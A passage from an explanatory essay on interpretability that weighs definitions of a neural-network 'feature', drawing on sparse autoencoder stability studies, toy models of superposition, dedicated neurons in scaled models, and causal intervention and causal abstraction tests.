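| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents only by decoder direction.

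Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Although individual unstable latents differed between runs, together they occupied much the same subspace each time.

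Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They spread 80 directions through a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Real unstable latents might arise in the same way, because each run divides up a shared subspace differently. If so, the subspace may be a better candidate for a feature than any of the latents in it, as with the plane that contains the circle of weekdays.

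More training reduced the unstable share in the main GPT-2 setting, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success pooling the latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates and used the latents that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it was more stable than an ordinary one and almost as accurate.

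The latents an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents closely matched those in the larger run after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstructions came close to those of the larger run with much less data than the latents needed to become reproducible.

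Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if four conditions hold. The autoencoders must have the same objective, the samples must represent the same data well enough, training must approach an optimal solution, and all optimal solutions must contain the same latents. A defender of the definition needs to establish the last condition, which more data can't guarantee.

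### Sparse latents in random networks

The label scores for networks with random weights raise a different problem. Heap and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones of similar size, and in one version kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they gave the model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent embedding. They tested labels for 100 latents from each autoencoder.

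The trained and random versions had the closest scores in the largest model, where the control was near chance, and their scores differed more in smaller models. In the trained models, but not the random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than latents in earlier layers.

If features are sparse causes of the activation vectors, a random network that preserves the text's sparse structure may have them. An autoencoder that finds features in such a network would then be correct, and having features wouldn't require learning. A definition that limits features to what a network has learned needs a further condition. Reproducibility might help identify learned features, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed when they replaced a trained GPT-2 with a random one.

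Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They started its decoder directions at random and kept each one at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. These restricted autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on a test of editing facts in the model (0.73 compared with 0.72). However, a similarity of 0.8 leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6 in each direction, which weakens the result as evidence against sparse autoencoders. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the explained variation fell from 85% to 58%. They present their results as a criticism of the standard tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

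### Whatever the autoencoder finds

We could avoid the question of true causes by defining a feature as whatever a sparse autoencoder finds. This gives a clear procedure, but the results depend on the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty, the training data and, to a lesser extent, the random seed. Two researchers could study the same layer of a network and get different features because one used a larger dictionary.

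Researchers have to choose the autoencoder's settings to get a single set of features. If they prefer the dictionary whose latents look most like features, the definition is circular, because they must already know what features look like. Some researchers hope to avoid this judgement by choosing the dictionary that gives the best compression. Under this definition, we also couldn't say that an autoencoder had missed a feature or split one in two, because its output would always be correct.

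If features are the true causes of the activations, an autoencoder can be wrong about them, but we have no procedure for checking whether it is. Korznikov and colleagues could count the directions their autoencoders missed only because they had generated the data themselves. A separate objection is that latents describe a layer's activations, not the computation that produced them.

A more modest defence is that latents can be useful without being true units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues suggest trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

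Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, show how to test usefulness directly. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". They knew which names and positions mattered, so they could calculate a direction for each. The direction for "Mary" was the average activation vector for sentences with that answer minus the average for all sentences. They compared how well these directions and the latents of sparse autoencoders could rebuild the activations and change the names represented in them. Some autoencoders trained on sentences of this kind allowed edits about as effective as those made with the calculated directions, whether or not the latents matched those directions.

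This is good evidence that latents can be useful for a particular task. But the test requires researchers to know which properties matter, so it can't show that a dictionary is complete. A useful dictionary therefore isn't enough to rule out a feature for deception, because a latent for it might appear only in a larger dictionary or one trained with another seed.

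## Is a feature what a large enough network would give its own neuron?

Researchers who train wide dictionaries often treat them as stand-ins for a larger network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues used the same idea in 2022 when they described a feature as something a "sufficiently large" network would give its own neuron.

This definition is attractive because it can rule out "cat plus car" as a single feature. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars only because the network has too few neurons, a large enough network should give each its own neuron. The definition also allows for features that nobody can name, because it depends on what networks do with extra neurons, not on what people understand.

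### What "sufficiently large" means

Written out in full, the definition is a claim about many networks. A property is a feature if there is some size *N* such that networks of every larger size, trained the same way on the same data, reliably give the property a neuron. If we accept a failure rate of δ, the condition is:

there is an *N* such that, for every *n* > *N*, P(a trained network of size *n* has a neuron for the property) ≥ 1 − δ

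In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues compare their definition to the "epsilon-delta" definitions of calculus. For example, 1/*n* approaches zero because it stays within any tolerance we choose, however small, once *n* is large enough. The condition above refers only to finite networks, although Wattenberg and Viégas paraphrase the 2022 definition in terms of an infinitely large one.

The footnote also gives a weaker version, in which a property is a feature if it gets a dedicated neuron at some network size. A property that has its own neuron in a medium-sized network but loses it in a larger one is a feature only under this weaker version.

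Under either version, the network size required can differ from one property to the next, so there may be no network that gives every feature its own neuron. Suppose a network with *m* neurons represents 3*m* features and gives the *m*/2 most important ones a neuron each. The feature ranked 1,000th gets its own neuron once the network has 2,000 neurons, and every other feature gets one eventually. But in a network of any size, five-sixths of the features still share neurons. Elhage and colleagues expected something like this, so even under their own definition, listing the neurons of a huge network might not give a complete list of features.

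### Two features in one dimension

To study when features share, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model in which they knew the features because they had invented them. Each input **x** is a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature, and most of the numbers are usually zero. The network compresses this list into a shorter one, **h**, and then tries to recover the original:

**h** = *W***x**

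**x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it was stored in. Training minimises the squared error for each feature, multiplied by that feature's importance. Importance stands for how much the feature would help with a real task. For example, a floppy-ear detector would be important in a classifier that distinguishes many breeds of dog.

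The simplest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and that an active feature's strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network could use its one dimension in two ways.

It could store only one feature, with *W* = (1, 0). It then recovers that feature perfectly, and its best output for the other is always the average, *p*/2. The expected squared error is the variance of the feature it doesn't store, *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

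Alternatively, it could store the features as opposites, with *W* = (1, −1). Then **h** is the first strength minus the second. The network reads a positive **h** as the first feature and a negative **h** as the second, and ReLU sets the other output to zero. This recovers both strengths exactly unless both features are active. If their strengths are 0.9 and 0.4, **h** is 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5 and 0. Both outputs are too low by 0.4, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, so the total expected error is *p*² × 2 × 1/6 = *p*²/3.

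| Probability that each feature is active | Error if the network ignores the second feature | Error if the features share | The first keeps the dimension to itself if the second's importance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.057 (about 1/17) |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.005 (about 1/200) |

The two error columns treat the features as equally important. The last column sets the first feature's importance to 1 and shows how important the second must be for the two strategies to have the same weighted error, which is 2*p*/(4 − 5*p*). When *p* is 0.1, sharing cuts the error by about 90% for equally important features, and giving the first feature its own dimension is better only if the second's importance is below about 1/17. This threshold is lower for rarer features because they are seldom active together. With a second dimension, the network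 could store both features perfectly, so sharing would have no benefit.

This comparison covers only the purest strategies. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without **b** exactly and found that the best weights can lie between these strategies and change smoothly from one to the other. When both features are important and often active, the network can also store them in the same direction, with weights of about 0.71 each, which makes them indistinguishable.

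Elhage and colleagues found similar behavior in a larger network with five features of different importance and two dimensions. When all five features were usually active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU activation function, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

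### Why a neuron?

The compressed layer in this model doesn't have neurons in the usual sense, because the network applies no activation function there. With two features and two dimensions, the network could store the features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) or along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) and recover them equally well. The toy model therefore supports the prediction that an important feature gets a direction perpendicular to the others, but whether that direction is a neuron depends on the architecture. In layers without neurons, such as word embeddings, no feature gets its own neuron, however large the network is.

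Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with an activation function in the middle layer, and in these networks features did line up with neurons. The task was to calculate the absolute value of each feature, which turns −0.3 into 0.3 and leaves 0.3 unchanged. One ReLU neuron can't do this, but two can, because the absolute value of *x* is ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A network with three features and six neurons had more than enough neurons to give each feature its own, but it gave each feature two, one for positive values and one for negative values. If we count "positive *x*" and "negative *x*" as separate features, then the number of features depends on what the network has to calculate as well as on the data.

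In networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron had a single feature when the features were often active, and every neuron was highly polysemantic when they were very rarely active. At frequencies in between, the same network had both kinds of neuron, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons.

### Is the definition circular?

Elhage and colleagues call their definition "slightly circular". It would be circular if "sufficiently large" meant "large enough for every feature to have its own neuron", because we would have to know the features to tell whether a network was large enough. Writing the definition with an unspecified size *N* avoids this, since *N* is just a number.

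The word "dedicate" causes more trouble. A neuron is dedicated to cats if it responds to cats and to no other feature, which again assumes that we know what the other features are. The same problem affects attempts to measure how much of a dimension each feature has. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes features as competing for a limited total capacity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the formula for the capacity of a feature with direction **w**:

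capacity = ‖**w**‖⁴ / (sum of the squared dot products of **w** with every feature's direction, including itself)

A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others. In the example with two features stored as opposites, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. The formula for capacity includes a sum over all the features, so we can calculate capacity in a toy model but not in a network whose features we are trying to find. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) similarly notes that researchers generally don't know which input features are relevant.

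We can avoid this circularity by requiring only that the neuron's activity closely match the property, without mentioning other features. A neuron that responds to cats and cars would then count as dedicated to "cat plus car", and the word "reliably" would have to exclude it. If large networks consistently develop a neuron for cats, but mix cats with something different each time they run short of neurons, then "cat" is a feature and the mixtures are not. The definition therefore depends on this assumption about training, which could be false.

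Training may not separate features even when a network has room for all of them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks with at least as many dimensions as features. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and pressure to keep activity sparse kept them there. If this happened often enough to "cat" in very large networks, "cat" would not reliably get its own neuron, so it would not be a feature under this definition. It would be strange for an accident of the starting weights to rule it out.

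Another version of the idea is circular, and we can't repair it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks noisily simulate a much larger, sparser network with exactly the same features and no interference between them. Bereska and Gavves give a similar alternative definition, in which features are the elements that a network would ideally assign to individual neurons if it had enough neurons. But we can't specify an imaginary network with "the same features" unless we already know what those features are. Training a real larger network doesn't solve this, because it would probably use some of its extra neurons for properties that the smaller network ignored.

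### Is it testable?

Even if this definition isn't circular, it can't be checked, because no set of experiments covers every network size above *N*. If a property has no neuron in the largest network anyone has trained, a defender of the definition can say that *N* is larger still. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* also raises the difficulty that we don't know when a network is sufficiently large.

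This is a smaller problem for properties that already have neurons. Each larger network with a neuron for curves is evidence that curves are a feature, and scientists often support claims about limits with finite data in this way. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition or have only hypothesised, which are much more common.

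*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes three neurons in a small language model that respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else examined. This suggests that the model represents the phrase, but under the 2022 definition, whether the phrase is a feature depends on whether other, larger models would give it its own neuron.

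The answer may also depend on how those models are trained. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated parts of the toy-model study, found that the conditions for sharing are quite different with other activation functions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) turned superposition up or down in a similar model, without changing the data, by adjusting weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights at each step. So the same property could get its own dimension or share one, depending on that setting.

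We can require the larger network to use the same architecture, data and training settings as the network we are studying. But researchers can enlarge a network by adding layers or widening existing ones, and the best training settings can change with size. "The same way" therefore needs a rule for scaling up, and the choice of rule could affect which properties count as features.

### Curve detectors

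Curve detectors are the best example of this definition because they recur across vision models. People have studied them most closely in InceptionV1, an image classifier that has separate neurons for curves at different angles.

Even in InceptionV1, some curves have no neuron of their own. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and tested the latents on artificial curves. Some latents matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at angles that had no neuron. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The autoencoder split most of that neuron's activity between three latents, one for each curve and one for both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the latent for both curves became weaker and the separate ones became stronger.

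If the definition is right about curves, a larger version of InceptionV1 should have neurons for the missing angles and should split the double detector. Gorton's study did not test this, because it used only the original network, and the sparsity penalty could itself favour separate latents. It is also unclear when the splitting should stop. Angles vary continuously, so a still larger network might have separate neurons for curves at 40° and 41°. The definition would then count both as features, but perhaps not the broader "curve at about 40°" that the smaller network detects.

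### Do neurons become more specialised as networks grow?

Gurnee and colleagues came closest to testing the definition directly. They studied seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the same collection of text. The smallest model has about 12,000 neurons of the kind they studied, and the largest has about 524,000. For each of more than 100 properties, they trained probes to predict the property from a limited number of neurons, sometimes just one. If a single neuron predicts a property well, it may be dedicated to that property.

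On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a property, as we would expect from the definition, but the pattern varied by property. Some facts about people, such as their occupations, had a single neuron that represented them well only in larger models. The representation of many properties, including parts of speech, changed little with model size. For some simple properties of the text, the smallest models did best.

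Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some neurons split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting in online posts. Text in capitals would then be a feature if the definition requires a neuron at some model size, but not if it requires one at every larger size too. The stricter version might count only the narrowest categories as features, and if splitting never stops, there may be no narrowest categories.

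It is hard to establish that a neuron is dedicated to anything. One neuron responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Another seems to detect French. Removing a single French neuron increased the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8% and had little effect on other languages. But the French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and the researchers couldn't rule out rare responses to something else. Another neuron appeared to detect the titles of scientific papers, with a score above 0.95 out of 1, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings.

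*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which people tried to interpret parts of nine vision networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training datasets made the parts easier to interpret, and some of the newest networks were harder to interpret than older ones. This is evidence against the hope that scale will produce neurons people can understand. It is weaker evidence against the definition, because a neuron could be dedicated to a property that people don't recognise.

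### Superposition in large language models

Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined the last step of each model, which has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and treated each token as a feature. A vocabulary can have more than 50,000 tokens, but the vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions. A model could avoid superposition only by giving most tokens vectors close to zero. Instead, the models represented all the tokens with overlapping vectors, which Liu and colleagues call strong superposition.

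The overlaps became smaller as the models became wider. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/*m* for a layer with *m* dimensions, so a typical overlap is about 0.03 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 with 4,000. Random directions would show the same trend, so it isn't evidence that the models found an especially good arrangement. But it does suggest that we could keep the definition if we required a feature's overlap with any other to fall below a chosen tolerance in large enough networks, rather than requiring exactly perpendicular directions. As with capacity, though, measuring the overlaps requires a list of the other features. Liu and colleagues could measure them because they had decided in advance that the features were tokens.

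Their study shows that superposition persists across a very wide range of model sizes. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had left open whether it would disappear with enough scale. If the supply of useful but rare properties is effectively unlimited, a larger network may represent more of them and still rely on superposition. The study covers only the last step, where there are no neurons, so it doesn't show whether a property such as "text in French" shares a neuron.

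### Training networks to use dedicated neurons

Researchers have also tried to train networks so that more features have their own neurons. In the toy model, adding a penalty on activity in the compressed layer removes superposition but makes the network less accurate. An earlier attempt in language models used a new activation function, the Softmax Linear Unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this function increased the share of neurons that respond to a single understandable concept without harming performance.

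Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. For a set of simple tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with similar overall performance.

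One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The model used one neuron that is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The second neuron works like the pair of opposites in the toy model. We could say that "double" and "single" share a neuron, or that "type of quotation mark" has its own neuron. The definition doesn't settle which description is right, even though we know exactly what the neuron does.

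Sparse weights also make individual connections easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time, asked a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for about 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most of the sampled weights had no simple rule that passed the test, even in the sparse models.

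These networks are only indirect evidence about the definition, because the definition refers to larger networks trained the same way, and sparse training deliberately favours dedicated neurons. A property that gets its own neuron in sparse training might never get one in an ordinary network of any size. To connect sparse and ordinary networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. This is some evidence that the sparse model's neuron corresponds to something in the ordinary model, although the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

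Gao and colleagues found that making sparse models larger, while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, improved both performance and interpretability. But the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and some concepts remain spread over several neurons that also have other functions. They suggest that much wider models, with millions of neurons per layer instead of thousands, might separate these concepts, but also that a little superposition might always be advantageous. In that case, some properties that networks represent and use would never get their own neuron, and the definition would wrongly exclude them.

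## Is a feature whatever changes behaviour in the right way when altered?

A network may use a property that has no dedicated neuron, so we could define features by how the network uses them. Under this causal definition, a feature is an internal state that varies with some property of the input, and altering that state changes the network's behaviour as a change in the property should. A state for "French" would count if it differed between French and English text, and if altering it made a language model continue an English passage in French. The state doesn't have to be a neuron or a direction.

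### Information that a model doesn't use

Probes show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing information from the vectors of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vector for each word. They then removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to the step that predicts the word.

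Removing directions can do damage whatever those directions represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In their main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it normally got about 94% right:

| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Words right after random removal | Words right after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
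| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Under the causal definition, the start of a phrase is therefore not a feature of BERT's final layer, while part of speech is. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage.

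The kind of damage matters too. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences the altered model replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". We would expect these mistakes from a model that can no longer use part of speech to choose a word.

A lack of damage is weaker evidence. With the words hidden, removing information about where phrases end from BERT's final vectors lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, but BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The method also leaves behind any information that a linear probe can't read. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered most of it, and probes on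 those layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Removal is one of three common interventions. To compare them, we return to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier research suggested that the smallest GPT-2 model detects the repeated name and predicts the other one. Some parts of the model signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and others use this signal to select which name to copy. Suppose we suspect that a direction **v** carries this signal in an activation vector **h**.

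*Ablation* removes the signal. We can set the reading along **v** to zero, by replacing **h** with **h** − (**v** · **h**)**v**, or to its average over many sentences. If the model's preference for Mary depends on the signal, that preference should disappear.

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction, giving **h** + α**v**. With the right sign for α, the model should answer "John". But we have to choose the size of α, and a large value can produce an activation vector unlike any that a real sentence produces.

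*Interchange interventions*, also called activation patching, take the new value from a second input. We could use "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to", where the repeated name comes first. If its activation vector is **h′**, we replace **h** with

**h** + (**v** · **h′** − **v** · **h**)**v**

For example, if the reading along **v** is 2 for the original sentence and −3 for the second, we subtract 5**v**. The model should then process the original sentence as if Mary, the first of its two names, were the repeated one, and answer "John".

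This prediction would fail if **v** represented the correct answer instead of the position. The swap would then change nothing, because the answer to both sentences is "Mary". Ablation couldn't distinguish these two possibilities, since losing either kind of information could make the model answer incorrectly.

### Matching a network to a simpler program

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this kind of test into a general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They compare studying a large network to studying the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact and a useful explanation needs larger-scale ones. The theory defines when a short program, called a high-level model, correctly describes a network.

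A program for the example sentence could have one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name, and output the name in the other position. To compare it with GPT-2, we need an alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines this as a division of the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable in the program and one for leftovers, with a rule that translates each block's state into the value of its variable. The program is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

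- alter a block in the network, let the network run, and translate its final state;
- translate the alteration first, make it in the program, and let the program run.

Researchers can't try every alteration, so they swap values between many pairs of inputs. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the program.

The blocks were originally groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes and extends, also finds variables that are spread across neurons. It learns a rotation of activation space so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the program predicts. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the accuracy measure still assumes that different variables occupy separate parts of the activations, which may not be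 true of real networks.

Under this version of the causal definition, a feature is a part of the network that we can align with a variable in a program that passes the test.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

A direction can pass a swapping test even if the network doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three neurons. For an input *x*, their values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is the third value minus twice the second. The first neuron has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so the network copies its input through the third.

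Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and swap in a value from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). We swap along the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0), which doesn't involve the third neuron. The values along this direction are 0.71 in the first run and 3.54 in the second, so we add 2.83 times the direction to the first run's neurons, which become (3, −2, 1). The output is 1 − 2 × (−2) = 5, the same as if we had changed the input to 5.

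This direction seems to meet the causal definition, since it varies with the input and swapping activations along it changes the output in the right way. But only the first neuron varies with the input, and only the second can affect the output. The swap uses the first neuron's variation to activate the second, which puts the network in a state that no input could produce.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position of the repeated name in two places. One was a block of neurons that, according to earlier research, plays no significant part in the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, where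 more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference for the right name | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

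Swapping the single direction had a much larger effect than swapping the whole block, though swapping the whole block should work at least as well if the block carried the signal. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that later layers can't read. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after giving the block random weights. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so they recommend intervening in places all the information must pass through, and tracing which parts of the model write to a direction.

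The same problem affects research on where models store facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in blocks of GPT-2 XL that could change which fact the model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but swapping a whole block had a negligible effect. They also proved that swapping along one of these directions is equivalent to making a small edit to the model's weights. This could explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

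Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and describe such cases as "simply discoveries about distributed representations". Geiger is also an author of the paper being replied to. They point out that a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, a swap along the third neuron changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But part of that direction is also disconnected, because a change in the third neuron can cancel a change in the second. If we remove this part, the swap changes the output only to 1.8. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives 2.6, so here the wrong direction scores better on the test.

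Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in the block counts as a success for distributed alignment search. They consider an accuracy of 4% a failure to find anything; their own experiment on the residual stream reached about 70%. The other measure can exaggerate small effects, because lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of GPT-2 share this task, so altering one can matter without reversing many answers. For the factual examples, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it would probably not work for others.

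These objections weaken the evidence that the problem is common in language models, but the three-neuron example still counts against the simple causal definition. We could add the condition that, when the network processes real inputs, the part of the state that varies with the property must also be the part that affects behaviour. This excludes the misleading direction, but it is hard to check in a large network because we don't know all the states that real inputs can produce.

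### Any network, any algorithm

Distributed alignment search rotates activation space, so it can only find variables that the network represents linearly. The theory of causal abstraction has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible translation of the activations, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

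- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- every layer produces a different activation vector for each input;
- in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The translation can work roughly like a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation vector, the translation can identify the input and compute the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can look up an activation vector that makes the rest of the network produce the output the algorithm would give. The translation then implements the algorithm, and the network itself might work in a completely different way.

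Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They trained flexible nonlinear maps to align Pythia language models with a simple algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

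A causal condition meant to exclude features in random networks can fail, because a flexible enough translation can supply the missing behaviour during the intervention. We therefore have to restrict the translation, and with each restriction we assume something about the form of features. We assume that features line up with neurons if we allow only groups of neurons, and that they are directions or other linear subspaces if we allow only rotations. A successful test using rotations is poor evidence that features in general are linear, because it couldn't have found any other kind.

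Allowing only linear maps would also exclude the onion representations in small recurrent networks, where the interventions that worked were nonlinear but simple. A limit on complexity seems more reasonable, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set one. Researchers had the same difficulty with powerful probes, which can learn a task themselves. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely, so Sutter and colleagues find them intuitively more trustworthy, but can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task.

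Testing on new kinds of input may help. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, as we would expect from a lookup table. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) responds by separating two aims. If the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one network, such a map seems to be enough. But researchers usually want to know whether a network has learned a general algorithm, which should also work on new cases.

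An ordinary test set may not be enough, since Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on unseen inputs that resembled the training data. Joshi and colleagues give a similar warning about interventions that make a model refuse requests. These experiments show that altering certain activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are the model's only mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to bypass its safeguards.

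### What is "the right way"?

To say that an alteration changed behaviour in the right way, we need to know which property we are testing and what changing it should do. The definition isn't circular if this expectation comes from somewhere other than the intervention. For example, we know that "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a book to" should end with "John" without knowing anything about GPT-2's features.

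We could also take the expectation from the network's own behaviour. We would run GPT-2 on that sentence, then on the original sentence with the suspected feature altered, and check whether the outputs match. This version allows for features that lead to mistakes. If a model wrongly treats every message in capital letters as angry, altering its state for capitals should reproduce that mistake, not the correct response. But we need to change the property in the input without changing anything else relevant, which is easier for the order of names than for deception.

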